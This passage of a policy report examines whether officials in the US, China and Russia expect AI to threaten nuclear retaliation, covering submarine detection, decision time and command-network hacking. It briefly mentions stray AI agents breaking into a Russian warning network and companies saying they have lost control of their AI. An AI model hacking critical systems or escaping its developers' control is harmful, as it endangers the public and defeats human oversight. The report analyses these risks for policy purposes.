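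Michael's reporting system could still help in a nuclear crisis. If stray AI agents broke into a Russian warning network and the system alerted Washington within hours, rather than after a week as in the Hugging Face case, American officials could explain the intrusion to Moscow soon enough for the explanation to help. The task force seems to want the system for other reasons, and to be useful in such a crisis it would need a link to the people who talk to Russia.

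### Resources

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* on 14 October 2026. The report covers "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making the AI it uses now safe and trustworthy. It is a useful check on the Pentagon's ambitions because it shows how well the department handles an easier task than preparing for AGI, which the report does not assess.

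The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Its chief digital and AI officer had supported the responsible use of AI since 2022, but GAO found problems with collaboration and staffing. The forum where parts of the department were supposed to settle questions about Responsible AI had no defined roles or set meeting frequency, and GAO recommended that the officer establish both. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out its earlier recommendations on AI, which implies that some of them were still outstanding.

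The officer also lost standing in August 2025, when the post stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary and began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering. Harrigan wanted to make this office responsible for the war games, the response plans and the course for every general. The office already has trouble finding people to oversee present AI, so it would probably struggle to prepare for future AI unless Congress paid for extra staff.

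The Pentagon also assesses AI more slowly than it adopts it. In another part of the 2026 act, Congress gave the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models, and until January 2028 to finish assessing its major systems. Companies release new frontier models many times a year, so some may be obsolete before they are assessed. A "major" system is one with at least 500 users in a year. Basumallik and colleagues worry that this could leave out the most powerful systems, if only a few people have access to them. An AI tool for the few officers who judge missile warnings could also fall below the threshold, although nuclear command systems have their own certification.

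The steering committee's subject is the closest to Amodei's, but Congress gave it no money. Its members could borrow staff from their own offices, and a good report doesn't need a large budget. But a department that can provide AI to perhaps 2 million people a week could easily afford a few dozen analysts to study AGI if its leaders considered this urgent.

### What classified plans might contain

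Public documents cannot show whether the military has already studied the threat. Trump's June memorandum called for a classified annex by early September, and the steering committee may put the most sensitive part of its report in a classified annex of its own. Nuclear war plans are secret, as are most estimates of how well American submarines can hide.

Officials would have good reasons to keep quiet. If they had found that AI might expose American submarines, publishing the finding would show enemies where to direct their research and could make allies doubt American protection. If they thought AI might expose Chinese submarines, they would have even more reason for secrecy, because China could respond as soon as it knew. We would therefore expect silence about the third belief whether the government had thought hard about it or never considered it.

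Members of the armed services committees and their staff receive classified briefings and know more about the Pentagon's plans than the public does. Yet in December 2025 they thought it necessary to order a basic assessment of AGI, and six months later Harrigan wanted to order war games and response plans. This is weak evidence that the Pentagon had not done such work. It may well have done it without telling them, since the executive branch shows its war plans to very few legislators.

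Secrecy is a weaker explanation for why no public office is responsible for the problem. The United States openly runs large programmes to make its nuclear command network more robust and its submarines quieter, and it says in general terms what they are for. It could also assign someone to monitor AI's effect on deterrence without revealing anything useful to an enemy. The public part of the steering committee's report will be a fair test of the secrecy explanation, because the committee could name the survival of nuclear forces as a question for study there and leave the answer to the annex.

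## What officials say in interviews and public statements

Former officials sometimes tell interviewers things that would never appear in a government strategy, such as that their colleagues found the subject odd. Serving leaders choose their words for the public, which in September 2026 was arguing about whether AI might kill everyone. Neither kind of statement can be taken at face value, but both fill some of the gaps that laws and memoranda leave.

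### The OpenAI interviews

Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI interviewed senior national security figures and a few economists for their February 2026 paper on AI and international security. They thank 18 people by name. Eleven had held government posts, including H. R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden. Four others work at Los Alamos and Sandia, two of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. McMaster once held the job in Amodei's thought experiment, but they don't quote him. They quote five of the 18 by name and one person anonymously.

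Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the problem was "massive uncertainty". Decision-makers hear from some people that AI will end the human race and from others that it can't add four-digit numbers, which leaves them little basis for deciding how to protect submarines that may serve until about 2080. Nobody Pruet and colleagues interviewed was confident that they could predict the future or that they knew the best course of action.

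Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, thought AI's effect on the armed forces would depend less on the technology than on how well they adopted it. He compared them to a person sitting at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Pruet and colleagues report that interviewees often called adoption the decisive factor.

The anonymous expert said that the field had a "visceral belief gap" rather than an information gap. In the expert's view, officials have read about rapid progress in AI but don't feel it strongly enough to act. Pruet and colleagues take this to mean that officials need to experiment and train with the technology themselves.

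Shanahan and the anonymous expert disagree about whether officials lack information about advanced AI or have it and don't believe it. If they lack it, waiting may be reasonable and a good report from the AI Futures Steering Committee would help, but another report will change little if the problem is disbelief. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform gives staff direct experience of AI, but only of today's models. Staff who have seen a chatbot make mistakes in a supply spreadsheet may find it harder to imagine a "country of geniuses".

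Two interviewees came close to expressing the third belief, that AI could weaken nuclear retaliation. Shanahan said that AI could by itself become "a central driver of strategic stability". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, saw a "massive risk" that enemies would use AI to find American forces, because those forces operate in patterns. A habit in missile submarines' patrols would be that kind of pattern, though she was not speaking of submarines in particular. If the Navy noticed the habit before an enemy did, it could fairly cheaply make its patrols more random.

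In his quoted remarks, Pat Fitch, a deputy director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, discussed AI's economic effects rather than nuclear weapons. He thought a country that reached powerful AI first, and quietly used it to develop fusion energy or a $500 electric car, could "own the economy of the world".

Pruet and colleagues conclude that the national security community has reached no consensus on how to preserve international security as AI becomes much more capable. This is their judgement, as they did not put the same question to everyone. They suspect that uncertainty has led to inaction, since expensive preparations look premature if scientists can't say whether AI will overturn present defences. The result may be "false stability", which lasts only until someone makes a discovery that overturns them. They add that much of the argument about timing is now between two years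 and ten, and that security institutions change too slowly for the difference to matter much.

The interviews are weak evidence of what officials in general think. OpenAI sells AI, and its paper recommends that AI companies supply the missing technical knowledge, which would give OpenAI more influence over security policy. Pruet and colleagues don't explain how they chose their interviewees or what they asked, and they write "often" and "several" instead of giving numbers. At least four of the 18 interviewees (Danzig, Shanahan, Michael Horowitz and Jason Matheny) had already written or testified about AI and security, so the group probably overrepresents people who find the subject important. The paper doesn't list any interviewee as currently holding a post in the Pentagon, the White House or an intelligence agency.

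Pruet and colleagues report doubt and confusion among security leaders. This makes their account more believable, because one might expect a company that sells AI to report that these leaders were convinced of its power. However, the doubt also helps their case for more research by AI companies.

### How nuclear staff received the subject

In the ChinaTalk podcast transcript *Nukes and AI*, two former officials describe what happened when they raised AI with people who work on nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi was senior director for arms control at the National Security Council and now works at Sandia, but he was speaking for himself. Chris McGuire worked on US-Russian arms control at the State Department before moving to technology policy.

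Vaddi recalls that nuclear specialists in the Biden administration asked why they needed to discuss AI at all. Most did not see why AI would change much or how anyone would apply it. They were also dealing with late and expensive modernisation programmes, the growth of China's arsenal and Russian threats to NATO. They may have been right to put these problems first, since they already existed.

In mid-2021, while working at the White House, McGuire suggested that the United States declare publicly that it would not use AI for nuclear decisions. He remembers the reaction at the Pentagon as "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?" The promise to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear launches went into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and he thinks this was almost because the Pentagon had more important things to argue about.

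If McGuire remembers correctly, the Pentagon at first thought the best-known American commitment on AI and nuclear weapons was too obvious to need saying, so the commitment is poor evidence that the department took AI seriously in 2022. He says attitudes have changed a great deal since then, and that the possibility of a machine deciding to launch American weapons is now a high-level risk that "everyone thinks about daily". He is not referring to the risk that a rival's AI might find those weapons.

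Lack of expertise is part of the problem. Vaddi says he can't keep up with McGuire when they discuss what AI can do for Vaddi's own field, and he thinks the same is true of many people who now work on AI in nuclear policy. Nikita Lalwani, the former White House technology director, told 80,000 Hours that AI and nuclear specialists are "sometimes disparate communities". She wants governments to hire people who understand AI well enough to turn that knowledge into nuclear policy. She also thinks governments should take the possibility of a very rapid advance in AI seriously, even if they consider it unlikely.

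The host went further and suggested that the two communities had no dialogue at all, but managers from nuclear weapons laboratories did speak to OpenAI for its paper. Lalwani's co-author Sam Winter-Levy is more hopeful about governments. He argues that, with so much at stake, something would have to go wrong for a nuclear power not to give significant attention to threats to its second strike. Vaddi's account suggests this could happen if busy people put off a problem that belongs to another department.

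### Two former officials disagree about submarines

Vaddi and McGuire also discussed whether AI could make the oceans "transparent". Vaddi doesn't think this is close, though he can see it becoming a problem in the coming years. McGuire is "profoundly worried". He argues that AI will need much less of a signal to pick out a submarine, and that the United States cannot count on hiding such large vessels even for the next five to ten years. He would still build the Columbia class submarines, but would plan for the possibility that they will be easier to find than the Navy hopes.

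The engineering evidence favours Vaddi, at least while AI mainly improves the analysis of data from existing sensors. McGuire's argument rests largely on the size of submarines, which he exaggerates. He says a submarine weighs millions of tons, but a Columbia-class boat displaces about 21,000. Size also doesn't help a searcher whose sensors receive no signal. But he is right that a navy buying ships that will serve for 30 to 50 years has to plan for sensors that don't exist yet.

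Vaddi thinks even a 10 per cent increase in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces. Suppose this means an extra one-in-ten chance of losing each of ten submarines at sea. On average the United States would lose one boat, with about 70 warheads, and the chance of losing all ten would be one in ten billion if the losses were independent. Retaliation would remain almost certain. If officials would still change their deployments, AI could start an arms race long before it made a first strike possible.

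Vaddi also sees an opportunity for the United States. Drones already near the battlefield, he says, might find and destroy an enemy's mobile missile launchers with conventional explosives, so American planners would not need to reserve nuclear warheads for them. He says countries might agree in calmer times to leave one another's missile submarines alone. But American strategy involves threatening enemy nuclear forces, so he expects the United States to want the best detection technology. An official who thinks this way holds the third belief about other countries' weapons as well as his own country's, and may feel little urgency about solving the problem.

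He is less worried about hackers. He thinks scholars may have focused too much on cyber weaknesses in NC3, given how slowly AI is entering the system. That view underestimates the danger, because an attacker's AI can threaten a command network that uses no AI itself. The British tests of AI hacking are a better guide to this danger than how quickly the Pentagon adopts new software.

### AI in America's own nuclear forces

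Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that using AI in the nuclear chain of command would bring opportunities and risks. When War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign affairs, asked them again in 2026, they said AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was focusing on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work, and had recently used it to support operations in Iran. Some nuclear work continued, such as using AI to protect nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) from hackers.

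Their judgement fits the official documents, most of which are about adopting AI quickly for ordinary purposes. It also suggests that McGuire's claim that everyone thinks about nuclear risk from AI every day may be true only of the small group of people he talks to. But a low priority for AI in nuclear operations may simply reflect caution, and it doesn't show how hard the Pentagon is working to protect submarines from other countries' AI.

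General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* (Cotton, 2024) that the command was developing decision-support tools that used AI but left people in charge. He said AI would help leaders make faster and better-informed decisions, but "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". He called for research into how errors might cascade from one AI model to another, how models might behave unexpectedly, and how AI might enter nuclear decisions indirectly.

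That last concern is more perceptive than the usual promise of human control. Even if the rules require a president to make the final decision himself, he might base it on a summary that software wrote from data that other software selected.

Cotton also said that Strategic Command had set up a division to analyse present and future threats to NC3. The division would count as an office, the second level on the scale of seriousness, if its analysts study hostile AI, but he didn't say whether they do. He acknowledged that adversaries were improving their AI and said that the United States was ahead and had to extend its lead. He did not discuss whether AI could find submarines or mobile missiles, but his audience was information technology specialists, so it was natural for him to concentrate on networks. The speech is two years old, and AI agents have since become far better at hacking.

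### Trump's "hoax" and his race

In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Trump repeatedly rejected the warnings. On 14 September he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference. Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026) quotes him as telling Huang that AI would not be taking over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Five days later, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*, he promised not to hinder the industry, which he thought might grow to as much as 25 per cent of the American economy.

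At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump announced that he would call AI of any kind "super intelligence", because he had decided that "artificial" made it sound fake, and said that "whoever wins super intelligence, wins". RedState's *Trump* (2026), an article on a partisan website, quotes his remarks at length. He went on to compare AI with the Industrial Revolution and the internet, so he seems to have been thinking mainly of wealth and prestige, although his words taken literally imply that a lead in AI would settle every contest between states, including nuclear ones.

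The "hoax" remarks are about AI turning on humanity by itself, which is the first worry in Amodei's thought experiment, about the intentions of the country of geniuses. A president could dismiss that worry and still fear that China might use powerful AI against American submarines. Trump plainly does care about China's progress. Amodei's complaint that many American policymakers dismiss powerful AI is therefore about half right in Trump's case, because he dismisses the danger from AI itself but takes seriously the possibility that China might have it.

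Lalwani had advised governments to be careful when talking about racing to build a wonder weapon, because such talk could encourage an expensive and dangerous nuclear competition. Trump's speech to the General Assembly was the kind of talk she had warned about, though Chinese and Russian officials may have dismissed it as salesmanship.

### Vance's conditional concern

Vice President JD Vance has been more willing than Trump to discuss what could go wrong with AI. In May he urged new Air Force officers not to "submit" to AI as it changed warfare (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*). He was talking about human judgement in general, but some of those graduates may later work in missile silos.

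In September, Vance told AI companies, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." According to The Tribune's *Don’t build “Frankenstein” and then ask for government regulation*, he rejected global governance of AI and wanted the companies to build defences instead. He complained that Anthropic's newest models could be used for hacking while businesses desperate to protect themselves could not get the defensive tools. In Blaze Media's *JD Vance to Steve Deace* (2026), he said that it worried him when companies announced they had lost control of their AI, and that he wanted to hold them accountable.

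Vance, however, sees no evidence that AGI will destroy human life and worries more about surveillance, according to *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”* (Arvinte, 2026), a Romanian account of a New York Post interview. In his reported remarks, he applies his argument about defensive tools only to private companies. It would apply to nuclear command too, because a defender who gets the best AI late will also be late to find the flaws in its own systems.

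### The Air Force and Congress

Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, runs the department that operates America's land-based nuclear missiles and its bombers. In the foreword to its AI strategy, quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Unveils AI, Data Strategies*, he wrote that AI would help the force "out-think, out-maneuver, and out-pace any adversary". He was interested in practical tools that the force could deploy quickly, and said it was not developing AI for its own sake.

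In September Meink called for the department to innovate faster than its adversaries as threats that use AI developed. ExecutiveGov's *Troy Meink on Air Force's Crewed-Uncrewed Force Design* lists his plans, which include at least 500 uncrewed combat aircraft by 2032. He also reported that the space-based interceptor programme had gone from contract to flight-ready hardware in under a year. Such interceptors would directly affect how many retaliating missiles get through, but Meink presented the programme as an example of fast procurement. His statements suggest that he believes AI is useful to armed forces and strongly wants to stay ahead, but they don't imply that he expects powerful AI.

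There is less evidence on Congress. Three Republicans pressed the Pentagon to prepare for AGI: Mike Rounds through a bill, Jim Banks through a letter and Pat Harrigan through an amendment. When the argument over AI safety broke out in September, Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that Trump might meet AI executives to discuss their responsibilities for safety and what role, if any, the government should have.

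David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that Senators Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, were demanding a pause in AI development. Sacks opposes a pause because he thinks it would "hand the frontier to China", so he is not an ideal source for the senators' reasons. His remark, in Financial Express' *From ‘hoax’ to ‘AI Force’*, is about who leads in AI and doesn't address whether a pause would give nuclear powers time to protect their forces.

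### Who holds which belief

The table sorts these remarks by the three beliefs about AI. "No remark" means that the statements described above don't address the point, though the person may have discussed it elsewhere.

| Speaker | AI is useful to armed forces | Powerful AI could arrive within years | AI could weaken nuclear retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danzig | Yes, if they can absorb it | No remark | No remark |
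| Shanahan | No remark | Uncertain | Possibly |
| Neuberger | Yes | No remark | Partly: enemies could find forces through their patterns |
| McGuire | Yes, throughout NC3 | No remark | Yes, perhaps within 5 to 10 years |
| Vaddi | Yes | No remark | Not close, but possible in the coming years |
| Lalwani | No remark | Worth preparing for, even if unlikely | Probably not, unless AI advances very fast |
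| Cotton (2024) | Yes | No remark | Only through threats to command networks |
| Trump | Mostly interested in the economy | Unclear | No remark |
| Vance | Says it is changing warfare | No remark on timing | No remark |
| Meink | Yes | No remark | No remark |

Only Lalwani clearly connects the second and third beliefs. McGuire is the most alarmed about submarines, but what he fears would require only better detection, which quite narrow AI might provide. Shanahan thinks AI could drive strategic stability, but stresses that nobody knows what it will be able to do.

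The people who discuss threats to submarines have all left government, but their public statements may exaggerate the difference between former and serving officials. Podcast hosts and OpenAI's researchers seek out people with something to say about AI and nuclear weapons, while a serving admiral who knew that American submarines were becoming easier to find could not legally say so in public. Trump and Vance were answering questions about robots and regulation, and might say something more relevant if a reporter asked them whether AI could expose the submarine fleet.

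This report has no survey of officials or nuclear specialists on AGI, though one may exist. Such a survey would be much better evidence, and without one there is no way to tell whether McGuire or Vaddi speaks for more of their former colleagues. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed British members of parliament about automated nuclear threats, not AGI.

A useful survey would ask officials how likely powerful AI is by a given year, and how likely it would then be to undermine a country's ability to retaliate. An official who answered 50 per cent to the first question and 10 per cent to the second would put the combined risk at 5 per cent, as would one who gave the reverse answers. A submarine engineer might change the first official's mind about whether retaliation would still be possible, but the second would need to hear from someone who builds AI about how soon it could become powerful.

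## Evidence from China, Russia and US allies

Chinese military researchers write openly about whether AI could take away a country's ability to retaliate, a question few serving American officials discuss in public. On 23 November 2026 the *New York Times* published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies by military and civilian researchers. Chris Buckley, its chief China correspondent, read the studies and interviewed experts and former US officials. According to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026), the main fear is that American AI could help US forces detect, track and strike China's missiles before China can fire back.

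Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told Buckley that China worries about an American attack as soon as any weapon leaves its hiding place or starts to move, according to a Taiwanese account of the review, UDN's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*. If he is right, China doubts that moving its mobile launchers, their main protection, would keep them safe. Crews could stay in their tunnels, but American planners may know where the tunnels are.

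Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told the newspaper that China gives these risks a lot of weight. He thinks China has to consider whether the United States might, in an extreme case, combine AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence to weaken Chinese retaliation. Pimpale's scenario for a disarming attack relies on much the same combination. China has more reason than Russia to fear such an attack, since SIPRI counts only 34 of China's 620 warheads as deployed.

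### The 90-second estimate

Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could use AI and other technologies to cut the time for a nuclear decision from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. The 90-second figure is the most widely repeated in the review. UDN describes the scenario as hypothetical, so the figure does not measure what the United States can do now.

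A faster decision would make little difference to a planned surprise attack on silos, because a president could take a week to decide. It would matter more against a mobile launcher that American sensors had just spotted. If the launcher can drive at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction and a submarine's missile takes ten minutes to arrive, the launcher could move up to 10 kilometres during the missile's flight, and up to another kilometre for each minute spent deciding whether to fire.

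| Time to decide | Distance the launcher could travel before impact | Area in which it might be |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 40 km | about 5,000 km² |
| 15 minutes | 25 km | about 2,000 km² |
| 90 seconds | 11.5 km | about 400 km² |

The attacker would have only a fifth to a twelfth as much ground to bombard, though the missile's flight time soon becomes the main limit on further reductions. If satellites could follow the launcher continuously and correct the missile's aim in flight, the decision time would hardly matter.

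A president probably could not make a considered decision in 90 seconds. AI might assess a warning and prepare the options almost instantly, but the president would still have to understand them, prove his identity and choose. In practice he would probably approve whatever the software recommended. When General Cotton ran Strategic Command, he ruled out letting AI make such decisions but wanted it to speed them up. According to UDN, China's missile forces are watching the command's plans closely, and may have noticed his interest in speed more than his refusal to let AI decide.

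Chinese experts have overestimated American AI before. In an older study, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that they tended to describe US military AI as more capable than public reporting supported, sometimes relying on outdated or inaccurate projections. CSET compared this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. The 90-second figure may be another overestimate, but it could still affect Chinese policy because governments prepare for attacks they believe are possible.

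### Warnings about false data

Some Chinese military researchers also distrust their own side's AI. Two military institutes warned this year that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command, according to Clubic, a French technology site.

In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) found similar worries in a separate review of more than 100 articles from journals and newspapers connected with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Some writers fear that an enemy could deceive Chinese AI with fake signals, maps and videos. Others describe "information cocoons", in which officers see only the explanations that an algorithm selects. The researchers also report a concern that AI will make mistakes so unlike human ones that its users fail to notice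 them.

These worries are sensible and apply to nuclear warning even where the writers had conventional battles in mind. A forged signal that causes an AI system to report incoming American missiles could do more damage than a forged video, because it might reach commanders as a sensor reading. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, told the *Times* that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape all the information leaders use to make them.

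### From published studies to official policy

Buckley's review doesn't establish what the Chinese government believes. La Nouvelle Tribune, a French-language news site, points out that it includes no official statement from Beijing and no proof that AI can already locate China's missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones. Strategists who think AI matters little to nuclear weapons also have less reason to write about it, so a reporter looking for studies on the subject will mostly find authors who think it important, and 100 such studies cannot show how common the fear is. Researchers at military institutes may also find it easier to publish on American threats than on Chinese failings.

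Open sources do have some value. In ChinaTalk's *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, the political scientist Fiona Cunningham explains that every military has to teach its own officers, and that a nuclear power has to reveal something about its forces to deter anyone. But she doesn't expect such material to disclose China's war plans or its leaders' thinking behind a decision.

China's government has made one relevant statement of its own, a white paper on arms control dated 27 November 2025. In it, the government repeated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first and to keep its nuclear forces at the minimum its security requires, as Liang (2026) reported for the Arms Control Association. It also warned about missile defence and the military use of space, cyberspace and AI. According to Jiang (2026), the white paper says these are changing the balance between strategic attack and defence and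 bringing "new shocks to global strategic stability".

This is only a mention, the lowest level on the scale of seriousness, and AI is one item in a list. But the American laws and strategies described earlier don't even mention the third belief, that AI could weaken nuclear retaliation. The white paper also has a diplomatic purpose. Jiang explains that Beijing blames the danger on the unilateralism of certain countries rather than on the technology, so its warning about AI is partly a complaint about the United States.

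President Xi's own recorded words are less specific. Several accounts of the *Times* review mention a meeting he held in July 2026 on the military uses of AI. This was probably the Politburo study session of 30 July, which covered the modernisation of the armed forces in general. *Xi Focus* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, has one sentence on AI. Xi called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and better information networks, to gradually build an "intelligent military system". He also spoke about combat training, corruption and the Communist Party's control of the army. Neither this report nor Xinhua's longer one in Chinese mentions nuclear weapons. The session is good evidence that Xi thinks AI is useful to armed forces, but it is little evidence of whether he worries about the threat to his missiles, because he would be unlikely to discuss that in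 a press release.

### Targeting software or powerful AI?

Most of the uses of AI that Chinese military writers describe would not require AI as capable as a "country of geniuses". The articles in RAND's review date from January 2024 to July 2025, and many are about kill chains, the steps from finding a target to destroying it. PLA researchers want AI to recognise ships and aircraft, predict what enemy drones will do, assign targets to weapons and coordinate swarms. Logistics comes next, including automated warehouses and software that predicts equipment failures. Wang and colleagues found news reports of AI being used in Chinese military logistics, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up decisions in battle.

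The PLA is trying to buy such tools as well as writing about them. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, in which it sought AI for command, surveillance and targeting. These requests are better evidence than journal articles, because an army that issues a request for proposals is usually preparing to spend money.

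Wang and colleagues found little discussion of AI escaping human control or causing a conflict to escalate. This seems to conflict with Buckley's findings, but the two reviews drew on different material. Most of the 16 journals RAND searched are technical, with titles such as *Control Theory and Applications* and *Tactical Missile Technology*, and an essay on nuclear strategy would probably appear elsewhere. RAND's search also ended more than a year before Buckley's review appeared. Wang and colleagues cannot tell whether PLA authors lack interest in these dangers, leave them to civilians or discuss them in classified journals.

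One worry in RAND's sample does bear on theories of preventive attack. Two professors at the PLA's Army Engineering University warn that enemies might attack the computing centres and power plants on which military AI depends. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten the same targets under mutual assured AI malfunction. But the professors were writing about wartime operations, and their warning doesn't imply that China expects an attack meant to stop it from reaching AGI.

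Observers disagree about whether Beijing expects AGI, partly because the Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or AI that is useful for many purposes. In the five-year plan it released in March 2026, the government promised to "explore" paths to developing 通用人工智能. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But in an online forum discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one participant replies that the same phrase has been in Chinese plans since 2017 and more likely means general-purpose AI. The promise takes up less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, calls the plan's tone on AI remarkably subdued.

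Specialists who look beyond this phrase also disagree. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* cites policy documents and the behaviour of companies such as Alibaba to argue that the party-state now regards general intelligence as attainable and necessary. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the story of a race misleading. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, writing about an earlier Politburo session on AI, likewise concluded that China hopes to win by using AI across its economy.

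Chinese companies are more explicit about AGI than the government. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, an online post about an article in the armed forces' newspaper, quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying "Our destination is AGI". It also reports that the head of Alibaba's Qwen team admitted in January 2026 that American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much computing power. If Chinese generals did expect AGI soon, that gap would give them strong reason to fear that the United States would get it first.

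The newspaper article shows that the PLA has at least published on AGI and war, though, as usual, it is unclear what the term means. Civilians are also allowed to discuss superintelligence. In February, the state newspaper China Daily published *Superintelligence development* (2026), in which Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued in an interview that safety should come first. But *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), a discussion published in July by Tsinghua's security centre, CISS, concentrated on AI in intelligence analysis, early warning, command links and autonomous weapons, all of which militaries are already pursuing.

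Chinese writers often seem to think AI could weaken nuclear retaliation, but they show few signs of expecting powerful AI within years. Congress did roughly the reverse when it ordered the Pentagon to study AGI but didn't mention nuclear forces. For mobile missiles, the Chinese position is easier to defend on present evidence, because better image analysis and more satellites could expose the missiles without a great leap in AI. That position may, however, leave China unprepared for a sudden advance in American science, which could produce new sensors as well as better software.

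### Silos, submarines and launch on warning

China's nuclear build-up began too early for AI to be the original cause, though it looks like a reasonable response to AI that can find missiles. According to UDN, Xi started expanding the force about ten years ago so that enough missiles would survive a first strike. Satellite images suggest that work at China's weapons plants sped up after 2019, as an analyst explains in Digi24's *Renașterea vechiului „imperiu nuclear interior” al Chinei*, whereas ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022.

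China's fear of detection is older still, and AI has made it more pressing. China at first protected its small arsenal by concealing how many weapons it had. According to Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, this stopped being enough as American detection improved, so China developed mobile and submarine-launched missiles. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, quotes a scholar at China's National Defense University who warned in 2018 that conventional precision weapons could threaten nuclear forces.

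Military fears may not fully explain China's nuclear build-up either. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that international experts were divided over whether China was responding to threats such as missile defence and precision weapons, or had wider political ambitions. A larger arsenal would serve both purposes, and it would help against AI even if nobody in Beijing ordered it for that reason. Without a stated link to powerful AI, the build-up doesn't belong at the top of the scale of seriousness.

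China has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts. Satellites can already see them easily, but better detection could still threaten them by showing an attacker which ones contain missiles. Liang reports that US intelligence believes about a third do, or roughly 107. An attacker who used two warheads on each silo would need 640 to destroy all of them, well over a third of America's deployed strategic warheads. If AI could identify the loaded silos from patterns of traffic, maintenance and communications, about 214 would be enough. China could respond cheaply by sending the same lorries and crews to the empty silos.

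Submarines are a better answer to AI that watches roads and deserts. China test-launched a long-range missile from one in July 2026, but its submarines are noisier than American ones and so easier to detect. China's Rocket Force, which controls most of its nuclear missiles, is also studying how AI could help ballistic and hypersonic missiles get past defences, according to Clubic. Success would raise the share of surviving missiles that reach their targets, even if China could not hide its launchers any better.

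The most dangerous response would be launch on warning. Missiles in known silos are hard to protect any other way, and a witness told US senators this year that Beijing was moving towards this posture, according to New Kerala's *US Senate Alarm*. The link with AI is less certain. *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي*, an account of Buckley's review in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, describes China's leaders as having to choose between launching on warning and risking the loss of their arsenal. Other accounts of the review don't mention this choice, so it may be Al Bayan's interpretation.

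The logic is sound, even if no Chinese study states it explicitly. A government that thinks its enemy can find its launchers and decide in 90 seconds will want to decide quickly too. Its officers would then have to rely on software to judge whether a warning was real, and Chinese researchers have warned that AI can amplify false data. If Chinese officers mistook a false warning for a real one and China launched, it would break its promise never to use nuclear weapons first while believing it was retaliating.

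La Nouvelle Tribune, citing Buckley's article, reports that the fear could also make China less willing to limit its arsenal. If China doubts that 620 warheads are enough, it will not readily agree to a limit near that number. American planners see the new silos and submarines and may conclude that they need better ways to find them.

### Russia

Russia has less reason for alarm. Scholars have instead focused on how Russian ideas about deterrence might interact with AI. Luba Zatsepina argues that AI's effect on nuclear decisions depends on the strategic assumptions of the people who use it. Nuclear powers understand deterrence differently, so using AI may lead them to misread one another more quickly.

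For example, suppose Russia sends its mobile missiles out of their garrisons as a warning, meaning to prevent a war. If American software is programmed to treat dispersal as preparation for an attack, it will report a rising threat. The United States then puts bombers on alert, and Russian software, built on Russian assumptions, reports a rising threat from the Americans. Tensions rise even though both systems work as designed and neither government wanted to escalate.

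Zatsepina adds that AI can make decisions faster and harder to understand, and that each side's fear of falling behind drives an arms race. She recommends that states be more open about how they use AI and take steps to build confidence between them. These measures would help most if governments also explained the purpose of particular military moves, since a government that knows its rival uses AI still can't tell how the software will interpret a column of lorries.

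Her argument is about AI as an adviser, and doesn't show whether Russian officials expect powerful AI or fear for their submarines. Russia's weapons don't make this any clearer, because its Poseidon torpedo could bypass missile defences whether or not those defences use AI.

### Britain and France

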